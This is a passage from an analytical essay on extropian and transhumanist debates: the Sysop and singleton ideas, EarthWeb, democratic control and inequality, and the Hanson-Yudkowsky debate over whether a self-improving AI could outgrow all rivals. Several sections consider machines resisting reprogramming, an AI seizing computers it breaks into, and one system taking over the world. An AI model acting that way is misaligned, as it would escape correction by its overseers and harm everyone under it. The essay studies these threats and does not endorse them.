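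Sandberg remarked that *Extropy* had already covered much of this in an article on "nanarchy". He probably meant a forum in the twelfth issue with Hanson, Drexler, Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and a contributor named Dinkelacker. Reboil's *Extropy* lists it under the description "Automated police & defense systems". Miller (2001) defined nanarchy as government and law enforcement by tiny machines or robots without human control. The machines would carry out set policies and resist attempts to overthrow or reprogram them, except through permitted channels. They resemble a variant of the Sysop that Gordon Worley called the Unix scenario, in which the lowest layer enforces rules without being conscious. Yudkowsky found that version less plausible but easier for people to accept, because they fear minds more than mechanisms.

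### Leitl's objection to absolute enforcement

Leitl thought that absolute control and absolute enforcement were "intrinsically evil", whoever exercised them, and did not much care which rules a Sysop would enforce. Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were intrinsically evil too. He saw no moral difference between making a crime impossible and threatening the criminal with prison, except that threats cause more fear and pain. He also could not see what would be wrong with perfectly enforcing the ban on slavery, which modern societies enforce imperfectly. But he called altering people's plans to remove bad intentions "entirely evil".

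The slavery example can also support Leitl. In 1850 the US Congress required citizens to help return people who had escaped from slavery, and many northerners openly refused. A perfect enforcer would have made their refusal impossible. Imperfect enforcement lets people resist bad rules and show others that the rules are bad, so perfect enforcement is attractive only if the rules are right or easy to correct.

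Unlike a law of physics, a guardian could change its mind. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence with no wish to boss people around could be as reliable a safeguard as a physical impossibility. This may be true of an AI whose motives are certain, but people living under a guardian would have to take its motives on trust.

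Leitl also expected that enforcing a fixed moral consensus would lead to stagnation. Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly AI would learn how humans form and improve their moral views and continue that process, rather than preserve its programmers' opinions. It would treat the programmers merely as examples of humans. This reply makes the comparison with physics harder to defend. A layer as fixed as gravity couldn't correct its mistakes, but people would have good reason to want a say in the rules of a layer that could revise them.

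Leitl wanted a ban on research into self-improving AI, so that people could become uploads first. Yudkowsky thought this was hopeless because attempts to slow research would stop universities before companies, companies before armies, and liberal democracies before rogue states. He also thought that anyone with enough computing power to run millions of uploads would have had enough to build an AI long before. He repeatedly asked Leitl for a concrete scenario, but Leitl did not give one.

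### EarthWeb

Alex Future Bokov proposed a guardian made of people. He called it EarthWeb, after a Marc Stiegler novel in which people around the world pool what they know through prediction markets much like Hanson's idea futures. Bokov granted that a superintelligent AI could do everything EarthWeb could and more, but he argued that EarthWeb would be easier to build, friendly to human goals by definition, and possibly good enough to prevent a runaway technological disaster. It could also enforce its decisions. If nanotechnology ran on some kind of operating system for matter, that system could carry out the consensus of markets and reputations as easily as the decisions of a single AI.

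In *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, Yudkowsky (2000) denied that EarthWeb would be reliably friendly. He thought it could make stupid mistakes, especially on emotional issues that were new to everyone, and he expected the first versions to consist of six billion people shouting their prejudices. He also thought that an operating system for matter would have to be superintelligent. Programmers could not secure Java's "sandboxes", which were supposed to keep web programs away from the rest of a computer, so he had no faith that they could build a secure sandbox for the solar system. He thought EarthWeb might at best be useful on the way to something more solid.

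Yudkowsky was right that "friendly by definition" claims too much. A prediction market can estimate what a policy will do, but somebody still has to choose the aim, and a majority can choose to harm a minority. But his point about sandboxes also weakens his own proposal, because the programmers who could not secure a web browser would have to write the first version of the Friendly AI, where a mistake could be permanent. He hoped that a mind, unlike an ordinary program, could help find its makers' errors, but as he acknowledged, this works only if the mind can recognize them as errors.

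### Bostrom's singleton

Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called the wider idea a singleton, which he defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and effectively controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A Sysop would be one example, and a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be others. A government of Earth would not count if independent space colonies were within reach.

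A singleton can exist without a ruler in the usual sense. Bostrom's broadest example is a moral code whose followers favor one another. Once enough agents follow it, the rest may find it in their interest to join, and if the code is detailed enough to coordinate the whole world, it is a singleton. This complicates the extropian dispute, because if every powerful AI upheld the same property law, as Hanson and Assadi hope, the result might be a singleton that arose spontaneously. A singleton could also contain a free market, as a liberal state does. The disagreement is therefore more about whether the enforcer at the top should have rivals than about markets.

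Bostrom thought that a good singleton could solve problems that a world of independent powers cannot. It could end arms races, which are expensive even without a war. It could prevent a race to colonise space in which, according to a model by Hanson, competitors would use up unowned resources. It could also stop a group with a decisive technological lead from taking everything, and redirect competition that was selecting for the wrong traits.

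The danger is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". A badly run country may lose ground to its neighbours or copy them, its people can leave, and other states can intervene. Under a bad singleton, there would be no other states to make any of this possible. Suppose that any government has a 10% chance of turning out terrible. With ten independent governments, the chance that all of them are terrible is one in ten billion. With a single government, the chance that everyone lives under a terrible one is one in ten. The average person faces the same 10% risk in both cases, but with ten governments, people under a terrible one would almost certainly have a better one to escape to and learn from.

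Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection would make a singleton easier to establish, while cryptography might make some kinds harder to establish. Once established, a singleton might last forever, since surveillance and lie detection could also expose any challenge before it became serious. If so, a mistake in setting up a singleton would be far worse than a mistake in leaving the world divided, because a divided world can still unite later.

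### Hayek and a superintelligent planner

Sandberg's information argument is close to Hayek's argument against central planning, which mostly doesn't apply to the Sysop. The Sysop would enforce a few general rules and leave individuals to decide the rest, such as how much tin to use or what to charge for peaches. This is roughly the role Hayek gave to government.

Consent is the main exception. A punch that would be assault in the street is acceptable in a boxing ring because the boxers have agreed to fight, so a guardian that forbids harm without consent has to determine whether people have consented. This is the sort of knowledge of time and place that Hayek thought no central authority could collect. A guardian with a copy on every street could often ask the people involved, but people change their minds, misunderstand what they are agreeing to and give in to pressure.

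Hayek's argument matters much more if a superintelligence does try to run the economy. If the only problem is that the necessary knowledge is scattered, such a planner might find today's economy simple. But as Sandberg argues, if people and firms also had powerful AIs, they would make more varied products and more complicated plans, and the planner would always be trying to catch up. This argument is strong if computing power is widely spread, but weak if the planner owns most of it.

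If the knowledge a planner needs arises only when people face real choices, the planner would have to predict those choices. A rough model of a shopper may be enough to predict whether they will buy peaches, but predicting decisions about how to live might require a model so detailed that it amounted to an upload of the person. The planner would then be running a society of simulated people to find out what the real ones wanted, and that simulation would include the market the planner was supposed to replace.

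A planner that worked through millions of copies would also have to move local knowledge between them, and might well use internal prices to do so, as Miller and Drexler proposed for computers. It would have a large advantage over a human bureaucracy, because copies with the same goal have no reason to lie to the central planner. Hayek's argument therefore gives a reason to expect that such planning would use a lot of resources, and that even a single ruler might use fewer by letting people trade, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence could not plan an economy.

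### The 2026 debate

On 9 January 2026 More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI online with Natasha Vita-More, another prominent member of the old mailing list. Yudkowsky no longer wants anyone to build a guardian, or any other superintelligence. He objects to "black boxes", systems whose makers cannot see how they work, and now thinks even a transparent design might not be enough, given how carelessly people have handled AI so far. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by an openly pro-AI writer, reports that Yudkowsky proposed a ban by treaty, under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would count the outcome as a success if humanity survived, even if that took a conventional war.

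*The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) accuses Yudkowsky of moving from one absolute, that a machine must control everything, to another, that no machine may exist. It summarises a blog post by someone who recalls hearing him present the Sysop to an audience of five in about 2001. But in both positions he holds that a single hostile superintelligence would be fatal and that scattered defences would not stop it. He lost confidence that anybody could build a friendly one. His treaty still needs an enforcer that no country can defy, though this one would be made up of governments and concerned with a single technology. The treaty is also close to the ban that he told Leitl in 2002 was wishful thinking.

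More mainly argued that delaying AI also kills people, because everyone is dying of ageing and advanced AI might help to prevent it. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary, he also argued that only a global authoritarian regime could stop AI development, and that such a regime would be an existential threat to freedom. He asked why many AIs with different training and different pressures on them would all turn against humans. Yudkowsky replied that they need not share any hostility, because an AI with a thousand goals, none of which includes human welfare, would treat people much as an AI with one such goal would.

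Miller holds a view close to More's. Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* describes a 2025 debate with Yudkowsky in which Miller argued that a pause would make a superintelligent singleton more likely. He regards such a singleton as the greatest danger. A pause would raise the risk presumably because it would stop law-abiding developers and leave anyone who cheats with fewer rivals.

Sandberg still prefers many imperfect defences, but he now distinguishes between kinds of threat. Nuclear weapons need control from the top, he said, while antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep computer viruses roughly in check without it. He placed AI somewhere in between. He thinks treaties can have real force, although AI will be harder to monitor than uranium enrichment as it becomes smaller and more efficient. Beyond treaties, he relies on the "Swiss cheese" model, in which every layer of protection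 has holes but few dangers get through all of them.

Five independent layers of defense that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in 100,000. Against a thousand attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1%. Against 100,000 attempts it is 63%, and it would be higher if the attacker could study the layers' weaknesses. Sandberg conceded that layered defenses eventually fail, and thought the practical question was whether people could add enough layers.

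Vita-More proposed "bilateral alignment", in which people give some weight to the preferences of AIs rather than only restraining them. She compared it to leaving some money on the table so that others will want to trade with you again. Her proposal has much in common with Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights, including its weakness if the AIs stop needing to trade. She also favoured merging with AI over fearing it.

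Yudkowsky and Sandberg came closest to agreement on uploads. Sandberg has long favoured copying human brains into computers as a slower route to superintelligence. Yudkowsky said he had "some hope" for a project in which a hundred extremely paranoid uploads would alter one member of the group, check the result and proceed step by step. He argued that many humans start out friendly and that it is possible to tell whether making them smarter has changed that. In 2000 he had refused to trust any human with a guardian's power, because he could not read a human's source code. He also now agrees with Leitl that uploads should come before AI. He used to object that somebody would build the AI first, and the treaty is his way of preventing that.

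## Objections about inequality and democratic control

A society of enhanced humans and AIs could avoid both war and a single ruler but still leave most of its members poor and powerless. Some of the people who raised this objection wanted the same technologies as the extropians and rejected only their politics. Goertzel built AI systems, and Hughes, who taught health policy, hoped that machines would make work unnecessary.

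Their objections combine three claims. Markets may distribute the gains unfairly. Consent may mean little when one party is in no position to refuse. And citizens, rather than companies or individuals, should perhaps decide what kinds of minds to build. These claims call for different remedies. A tax on the owners of AIs could correct an unfair distribution without giving anyone a vote on which AIs to build. Strict control of AI research by an elected government could still do nothing for the poor.

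### Moravec's rocket

In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) admired the extropians' courage and shared their anger at governments that stop people from experimenting on themselves. His evidence against their politics includes a 1993 exchange between Hans Moravec and the writer Mark Dery. Dery asked how robots would affect society and the economy. Moravec thought the question largely irrelevant, because humans would end up "like the second stage of a rocket", which falls away once it has done its job. He said that life on Earth had always included horrible deaths and failed projects, and that what matters in the long run is what remains. When Dery said he would not compare people at the bottom of society to failed strains of reptile, Moravec replied that he would.

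Goertzel granted that Moravec was playing devil's advocate. Even taken literally, Moravec's answer does not defend markets, since it implies that nobody need care whether the poor gain from them. But it made Goertzel doubt the more reassuring argument that wealth from unrestricted technology would trickle down to everyone. He thought that argument was plausible but wrong. He also complained that extropians and other libertarians gave it so little attention that he wondered how seriously they took it. He had once suggested on the mailing list that compassion was a universal value and that not all human dealings should be economic. A few members attacked him or answered in the style of Ayn Rand, and the list went back to its earlier topics.

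More answered this briefly. He wrote that the ideal extropian "will exude benevolence", and in his commentary on version 3.0 of the Principles he added that liberty must come with personal responsibility. In a very rich society, a little benevolence could be enough to provide for everyone. If the owners of AIs had a thousand times what it cost to keep everyone comfortable, they would need to give away only 0.1% of it. Americans already donate about 2% of national income, but much of that goes to churches and universities, and donors decide who deserves help. If enough of the rich were benevolent, their giving could meet the complaint about distribution, but everyone else would depend on their goodwill.

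Hughes repeated Moravec's remarks in his history of transhumanist politics and concluded that the Singularity would lift a technically skilled elite while probably wiping out everybody else. Yudkowsky had objected to this claim in January 2002, after reading an earlier version. He wrote that the Singularity Institute's publications contradicted it, as did the humanitarian reasons most people gave for getting involved. Hughes had also written that the Singularity appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action, and Yudkowsky asked in response whether the Institute's staff were "knitting sweaters". He also objected to the suggestion that belief in the Singularity was religious in origin, arguing that people had imagined winged angels long before the Wright brothers and this did not make flight impossible. In the March 2002 version, Hughes granted that the belief rested on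 rational arguments about measurable trends, but he kept the sentence about the elite.

Yudkowsky's correction is convincing about motives. However, he said he was there only to deal with the Singularity, and he did not discuss how a market would share its gains. If his Friendly AI worked, it could presumably provide for everyone regardless of what the market did, but that would depend on a few unelected programmers having built it well.

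### Who paid for the technology

Critics outside the movement attacked the idea that private enterprise had created the computer industry by itself. In *The Californian Ideology*, Barbrook and Cameron mention the "Extropian cult" only in passing. Their main target was a wider mixture of hippie culture and free-market politics, which they thought had become the orthodoxy of the information age. (*Polemic Becomes Canon*, Schneider's 2023 interview with Barbrook, dates the essay to 1995 and 1996.) Some of the ideology's followers expected computer networks to become an "electronic agora" where anyone could speak without censorship, while others expected an electronic marketplace. According to Barbrook and Cameron, its proponents promised both without examining either.

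Barbrook and Cameron used the history of computing to argue that technological progress is partly a collective achievement. The British government spent £17,470 on Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, an early calculating machine that he never finished. IBM built its first programmable digital computer after a request from the US Defense Department during the Korean War. For its first twenty years, the internet depended almost entirely on federal money. Hobbyists who freely shared their work developed the personal computer, and when Japanese firms threatened the American chip industry, Californian companies joined a state-sponsored cartel. Barbrook and Cameron concluded that the real question is what sort of mixed economy to have.

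Paulina Borsook, a contributor to *Wired*, made a similar case in her book *Cyberselfish* after debating More online in 1996. According to Salon's (2000) summary, she argued that the industry's account of its success left out decades of public spending on research, aerospace electronics, housing and universities. She also saw Silicon Valley's libertarianism as adolescent narcissism passing for politics, though even if she was right, that would not make the libertarians' arguments wrong. Publishers Weekly welcomed the book but noted that it described the mid-1990s and that Bill Gates had since given away billions.

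The history of public funding undermines the claim that the owners of technology companies created their wealth alone. The science fiction writer Damien Broderick, a long-standing member of the extropian list, used the same idea to defend a guaranteed income, because he expected automation to cause widespread unemployment. He argued that robots exist only because of what earlier generations built and learned, so all the descendants of those generations should inherit a share of what the robots produce. But past public funding doesn't show that governments should direct the industry now, just as building a road doesn't entitle a government to run the shops along it.

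Libertarians answer that the public already gets its share through cheap products. Penguin Random House's reissue of *Cyberselfish* comes 26 years after the first edition. Used copies had become hard to find, but anyone could read the text free online, as Reason's *The Cyberselfish Revival Shows Libertarianism Continues to Be Misunderstood* (2025) pointed out. This is a fair example of how technology spreads benefits when a copy costs almost nothing. But a society of digital minds would need large amounts of land, energy and computing hardware, which do not become free in the same way.

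### Sharing out the gains

Hughes (2001) set out his alternative in *Why democratic transhumanism*, a message to the extropian list. He started from a goal he thought libertarians and social democrats shared, the full development of human abilities, and treated liberty, equality and solidarity as means to it. He argued that libertarians see how coercion holds people back but pay little attention to whether everyone or only a few can develop their abilities. He supported a basic right to clone oneself and to use genetic engineering. He also wanted the Food and Drug Administration, which More would have abolished, to check that the techniques were safe, and national health insurance to pay for them. Otherwise, he feared a "genetic bourgeoisie" would emerge.

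He compared 1990s Russia with Germany and Sweden to show that markets need a state. This is evidence against anarcho-capitalists such as Bell, but not against Hayek, who also thought that markets need a government to enforce the law. Russia lacked both reliable courts and a generous welfare state, so its troubles are poor evidence about how much a working state should redistribute.

Hughes (2002), in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, admitted that comparisons between countries show little except that abolishing either markets or states generally works badly. He therefore appealed to transhumanists' own concerns to give them reasons to support a role for government. He argued that no company could buy insurance against accidentally destroying the biosphere, so governments have to prevent such disasters. (He reported that More had come to accept some preventive government policies.) Voters who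 feared a new class divide could also ban enhancement unless the state promised access for all. Finally, enhanced people would be a small minority who would need legal protection.

He also accused libertarian transhumanists of inconsistency, because they wanted to redesign the human body while praising the market for having grown naturally. This charge misses Hayek's main argument, which is that the knowledge needed to plan an economy is scattered among many people. That argument does not depend on markets being natural. Someone can plan changes to their own body and still doubt that anyone could plan an economy.

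Redistribution doesn't require giving up markets. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, which Bostrom and others drafted in the late 1990s, suggested that a society troubled by unequal access to enhancement should tax and provide free services rather than ban the technology. Similarly, under the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics, a government can reach any Pareto optimal outcome by changing who owns what at the start and then letting people trade, though this requires stricter conditions than the first theorem. In practice, taxes also change how much people work and invest. The science writer Ronald Bailey thought Hughes was weakest on this point. Reviewing Hughes's book *Citizen Cyborg* in Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway*, he complained that Hughes was busy redistributing wealth without considering how people create it.

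Bailey could also cite Hughes, who conceded that if the rich paid for early and risky versions of life extension and implants, everyone else would probably benefit from better and cheaper ones later. How much this helps depends on the delay. A treatment that costs $1 million and gets 20% cheaper every year takes about 21 years to reach $10,000, and people waiting for a treatment against ageing may die first. If an enhancement also raises the growth of its buyers' wealth from 3% to 10% a year, after those 21 years they will be about four times as rich as people who started with the same wealth but did not buy it. The lower price would not close that gap, so Bailey's reply answers the fear that the poor would get nothing, but not the complaint that the rich would pull far ahead.

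### Consent when refusal is unaffordable

Chislenko, whose hypereconomy would have put a price on almost everything, once told Goertzel that air should be metered and that people who could not pay should suffocate. He was half joking, and Goertzel remembered him as unfailingly kind. Goertzel later learned that the remark was a variation on Max More's often-repeated argument that people pollute the air because nobody owns it.

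The argument about pollution is partly right, because an owner of the air could charge a factory for dirtying it. But preventing pollution only requires that somebody can sue the factory, not that anyone can withhold air from the poor. A law could give everybody an equal share of the air. Goertzel imagined future despots selling air at fifty dollars per cubic metre, a price their customers would agree to because they would die without it.

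Consent to an offer shows only that the offer is better than the alternative. Suppose a person and a company can produce 100 units of income together, and they split equally whatever they gain over working apart.

| Person's income alone | Company's income alone | Gain from working together | Person receives | Company receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
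| 0 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 95 |

In every row, both sides gain and neither uses force, so a test based only on whether people contracted freely cannot distinguish the top row from the bottom one.

The best-known libertarian answer comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a choice between bad options is still voluntary if the people who narrowed the options acted within their rights. Forbidding the bargain in the bottom row would also leave the person with nothing instead of 5. Both points are reasonable, but the first depends on whether the company justly owned its property, and the second is a reason to improve people's alternatives rather than to ban bad bargains. Competition would help a little. If a second, identical company wanted the same person's help, the two might bid the price up to 10, but no higher, because either could earn 90 without that help. A guaranteed income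 would help more, because someone who could live without the job could refuse terms they hated, such as letting an employer alter their motives.

Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, argues that competition can also make it impractical to refuse an enhancement. Transhumanists defend "morphological freedom", the right to modify one's body or leave it alone. Thomas replies that people who decline an enhancement may become unemployable once their rivals have it, so they have to transcend their old limits just to conform. Suppose 100 equally able people compete for 10 jobs worth 150 each, and an enhancement costing 10 puts its users ahead of everyone without it. If nobody buys it, each person can expect 15 on average. But each person does better by buying it whatever the others do, so everyone buys it. Their chances of getting a job are then the same as before, but each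 can expect only 5 on average, so all are worse off even though all consented.

The example assumes that the enhancement only changes who wins. But a better memory might also make someone a better doctor, which would benefit patients. So Thomas's argument is stronger for enhancements that mainly improve a person's rank than for those that make people more useful to others. More's appeal to responsibility doesn't answer Thomas's argument, because even responsible people would need the jobs.

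### Who decides which minds to build

Hughes wanted democratic control over how technology develops, and thought that governments should guarantee its benefits rather than suppress it. Another list member, in an unsigned reply of January 2002, argued that this contradicted the World Transhumanist Association's declaration that people have a moral right to extend their abilities. If people have that right, the member reasoned, society may not stop anyone from exercising it peacefully, which is the libertarian position. This objection has force against a regulator that prevents an adult from taking an unapproved drug. But it is not an argument against taxation or health insurance, and a right to change oneself does not obviously include a right to create somebody else. A new AI is a separate being that may suffer, and it may harm people who had no part in the decision to create it.

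Bailey accused Hughes of "fetishizing democratic decision-making". In his view, liberal democracy began as an attempt to keep questions about the meaning of life out of politics, and people should have no vote on their neighbours' sex lives, drug use or reading. He pointed out that the social democracies Hughes admired were already restricting the technologies they both wanted. Germany, Austria and Norway, for example, banned the creation of human embryonic stem cell lines. He added that elected American politicians, not corporations, had ordered the sterilisation of tens of thousands of people.

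Bailey's examples are strong evidence that majorities can threaten the freedoms transhumanists care about. Hughes relied on a liberal state to protect minorities, but in 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. But Bailey's examples concern people's control over their own bodies and reproduction. Society leaves most decisions about having children to parents, partly because a child grows up slowly and has about as much power as anyone else. An AI that its owner could copy a million times would affect strangers far more.

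More went further in a 2003 passage quoted by Thomas, writing that democratic arrangements "have no intrinsic value" and hoping that people could improve on "monkey politics". Hughes also valued political equality partly as a means to human development, so the two disagreed less about whether democracy is valuable in itself than about whether anything better is available. Democratic control also has a problem when the decision is about creating minds, because if intelligent machines and posthumans became citizens, as Hughes wanted, current voters would be choosing the future electorate. Whoever made the most copies of minds might then win elections.

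In 2000 Goertzel took comfort in the extropians' obscurity, because he thought they were very unlikely to gain the power to impose their ideas on others. Thomas reports that similar ideas have since become popular among Silicon Valley billionaires. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, find a related attitude among the heads of AI companies, several of whom admire Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Banks imagined a society without poverty, in which superintelligent machines look after everyone. Boucher and McAvan worry that this vision satisfies the demand for equality but makes bypassing democracy seem acceptable.

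Liking certain novels is weak evidence of a person's political plans. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited the Culture in an essay in which he wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself and wanted people to work for that result. But the objection does not depend on what executives read, because people can refuse to buy an AI system and still lose their jobs to it or live under institutions that rely on it. They never agreed to those effects, so Bailey's case for keeping private choices private does not settle who should decide whether to build the system.

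## Whether one system would outgrow all the others

People in a market are protected mostly by having someone else to deal with. Customers can leave a bad seller, and Bell's protection agencies could unite against an aggressor. These protections fail if one AI becomes so much more capable than everyone else that it can take what it wants. The world would then have a singleton even if nobody intended to create one. Whether this happens depends largely on how fast an AI could improve itself and how quickly others could copy the improvements.

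### The 1998 discussion of Vinge

In September 1998 Hanson organised a discussion of Vernor Vinge's idea of the Singularity, partly on the extropian mailing list. Vinge replied to his critics that the change would probably be extremely fast, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He was especially afraid of a fast change during an arms race. He imagined two countries spying on each other and taking ever larger risks in the final hours, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win permanently.

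Vinge also wrote that the Singularity might not arrive if software improved only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so that each tenfold increase in computing power added the same small improvement. He suggested that if the builders of very large systems gave up conventional engineering for unpredictable, biological methods, the Singularity was probably on its way. Today's AI developers have done roughly that, since they train networks whose behaviour they cannot fully predict.

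More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought that even a very fast thinker would have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and firms, so a few superintelligences would not speed up the economy much. He also pointed out that scientists, who already have human-level intelligence, have not found it easy to build anything smarter.

Yudkowsky had illustrated the opposite view with a calculation. In it, human researchers double the speed of computers every two years. Once computers do the research, the first doubling takes two years, but the faster computers need only one year for the next, then six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, after which computing power would be infinite. Hanson objected that many more people were working on computer hardware than half a century earlier, yet the doubling time had not shrunk in proportion. Engineers had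 better tools, but their design problems had become harder too. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation as an illustration of feedback, not a forecast.

Sandberg was more interested in who would benefit. A new technology helps its first users get the next one, so their lead grows unless the technology spreads quickly. He thought much depended on the size of the smallest group that could keep developing technology by itself, which he guessed was somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy. If so, a laboratory of a few hundred people could not leave everyone else behind. But a laboratory that could run a million copies of a capable AI might have a workforce as large as a small nation's.

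### How an AI might run away

The two men resumed the argument in late 2008 on a blog they shared. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, reprint the posts. Yudkowsky predicted that at some point an AI would "go FOOM", meaning that within weeks or even hours it would become far smarter than anything else around. (He later allowed that it might take two years.)

His mechanism starts with an AI that can write programs. If someone asks it for a chess program, the result is better chess, but if someone asks it to improve a method it also uses itself, such as one for storing and retrieving memories, it can install the new version and do its next task better. Humans have never been able to do this. Writing and science improved people's knowledge and methods but did not change their brains.

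Yudkowsky compared an AI improving itself to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one more and grows if it produces slightly more than one. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to *k* more of the same size. The total from one initial improvement is then 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 100 if *k* is 0.99. If *k* is 1 or more, the improvements continue until the AI runs out of hardware or good ideas. He therefore expected an AI to improve either very little or explosively. Steady growth would require returns to diminish at just the right rate, which he considered unlikely.

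An AI improving slowly on a thousand processors might also cross the threshold by renting far more of them or breaking into poorly defended computers. Good software could do the same by suddenly making high-quality thinking much faster, since processors perform billions of steps a second and a neuron fires at most a hundred times a second.

Yudkowsky's main historical analogy was the origin of human intelligence. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and the two species share about 95% of their DNA, but only humans build cities, and four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one human. He imagined a sceptic before the rise of humans predicting that chimpanzees would share in the gains because they would be 95% as good at exchanging ideas, but chimpanzees got almost nothing.

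The analogy shows that a modest change in a brain can have enormous effects, but it is a single case, and human brains did not evolve for engineering. Perhaps chimpanzees fell so far behind because evolution had only just begun to favour the relevant abilities, whereas AI developers test for those abilities all the time and so might get the same gains in smaller steps. Hanson argued that chimpanzees failed to keep up because useful genes cannot cross from one species to another. An improved human brain could therefore spread only through more humans, while ideas can spread by imitation.

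### Why Hanson expected many small improvements

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has tools that help improve one another, and it keeps the improved versions to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team spent years building such tools, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But the team did not become dramatically more productive than anyone else, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought even a glimpse of modern software would not have saved it, because good tools need thousands of small insights,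 which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson made the same point about cities. He cited an estimate that the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of the people and businesses nearby. A deep theory of cities might therefore be worth trillions to whoever found it first. But nobody worries about this, he argued, because cities improve by getting many details right. He thought minds improve the same way. He distinguished a system's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many separate things it has learned, and he expected AI to improve mainly by accumulating content.

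Hanson's analogies were farming and industry, which both made the economy grow much faster. The first farmers and manufacturers did not keep the gains to themselves for long because others copied them. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this view with gears, which led to steam engines, which led to railways. Hanson thought the world economy might come to double every week to month, but he expected the growth to be widely shared.

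Engelbart's work is weaker evidence against one system outgrowing the others than it appears, because his tools helped people with some parts of their work but left the thinking to them. Yudkowsky was astonished that Hanson would compare a computer mouse to a larger prefrontal cortex. UberTool, Hanson's hypothetical toolmaking company, would be a much better investment if its tools could replace its engineers.

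The two also disagreed about how much an AI would have to improve. Hanson estimated that an AI would need to become about 10²⁰ times more capable to go from unimportant to able to take over the world. Twenty deep insights that each doubled its ability would multiply it by only about a million. Yudkowsky replied that programmers might spend years getting an AI to the critical point, after which it might need an improvement of between a hundredfold and a millionfold to master nanotechnology. Hanson's twenty insights would be just enough even at the top of that range. A runaway is therefore much more plausible if ordinary research has already produced most of the improvement.

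Hanson still doubts that one system would outgrow all the others. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his later description of the scenario, in which a single AI and its small team start with resources that are "tiny on a global scale" and then find one big innovation in software architecture. This version is out of date, because the companies now at the frontier are not tiny. A system that outgrew the others today would probably start inside one of the world's richest companies. That makes the scenario easier to imagine, though the system's growth would also be harder to hide.

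### Whether AIs could copy one another

An AI that improved quickly would not outgrow the others if they could copy what it learned. Yudkowsky thought copying would be hard. If two AIs see an apple, each forms its own concept of it, and even if they run the same code, neither can easily use the other's concept without a special language for sharing knowledge. He thought sharing would be much harder between AIs with different designs. In 2008, programmers could get data for a new AI system from elsewhere, but the system had to do its own learning.

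Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many incompatible forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then converge once companies have customers to satisfy. He expected AI developers to adopt common standards and share content. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless because a system that stores sentences about the world does not understand them.

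Later developments have supported Hanson's view on convergence and Yudkowsky's on Cyc. Most leading AI systems are built around the transformer, a neural network design Google researchers published in 2017, and they need enormous amounts of content. But they learn it from raw text and other data, and a single model can write programs, translate and give legal advice. Yudkowsky had expected such generality, although he rejected neural networks.

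He was also too pessimistic about copying. Developers can train one model on another's answers, a technique called distillation. The two models don't need the same internal concepts, because the knowledge passes between them in ordinary language. Researchers also change employers and take ideas with them. But a company can prevent distillation by keeping outsiders from using a model, and it can stop publishing its methods.

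### When a lead widens and when it closes

A leading country rarely pulls further and further ahead of the others. Its knowledge helps it discover more, but its discoveries also spread to other countries. Both effects would also apply to a leading AI.

Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead of its nearest rival on some scale of ability. Without copying, the lead would grow by a fraction *f* each year, because a more capable AI does better research. Each year the rival also closes a share *s* of the gap by copying. Next year's lead is then:

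this year's lead × (1 + *f*) × (1 − *s*)

After five years, a lead of 10 points becomes:

| Share of the gap closed by copying each year | If the lead would otherwise grow by half each year | If the lead would otherwise quadruple each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76 points | 10,240 points |
| 20% | 25 points | 3,355 points |
| 50% | 2.4 points | 320 points |
| 80% | 0.02 points | 3.3 points |

The lead closes if *s* is greater than *f*/(1 + *f*). This threshold is one third in the middle column and three quarters in the last, so copying half of the gap each year is enough in the first case but not in the second. Yudkowsky expected *f* to be large and *s* to be close to zero, while Hanson expected roughly the opposite.

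The one-year period is arbitrary. If the lead would otherwise quadruple every week, rivals would need to close three quarters of the gap every week to keep it from growing, and no company can train a large model or build a data centre that quickly. A fast enough leader would therefore keep pulling ahead even if everything leaked eventually.

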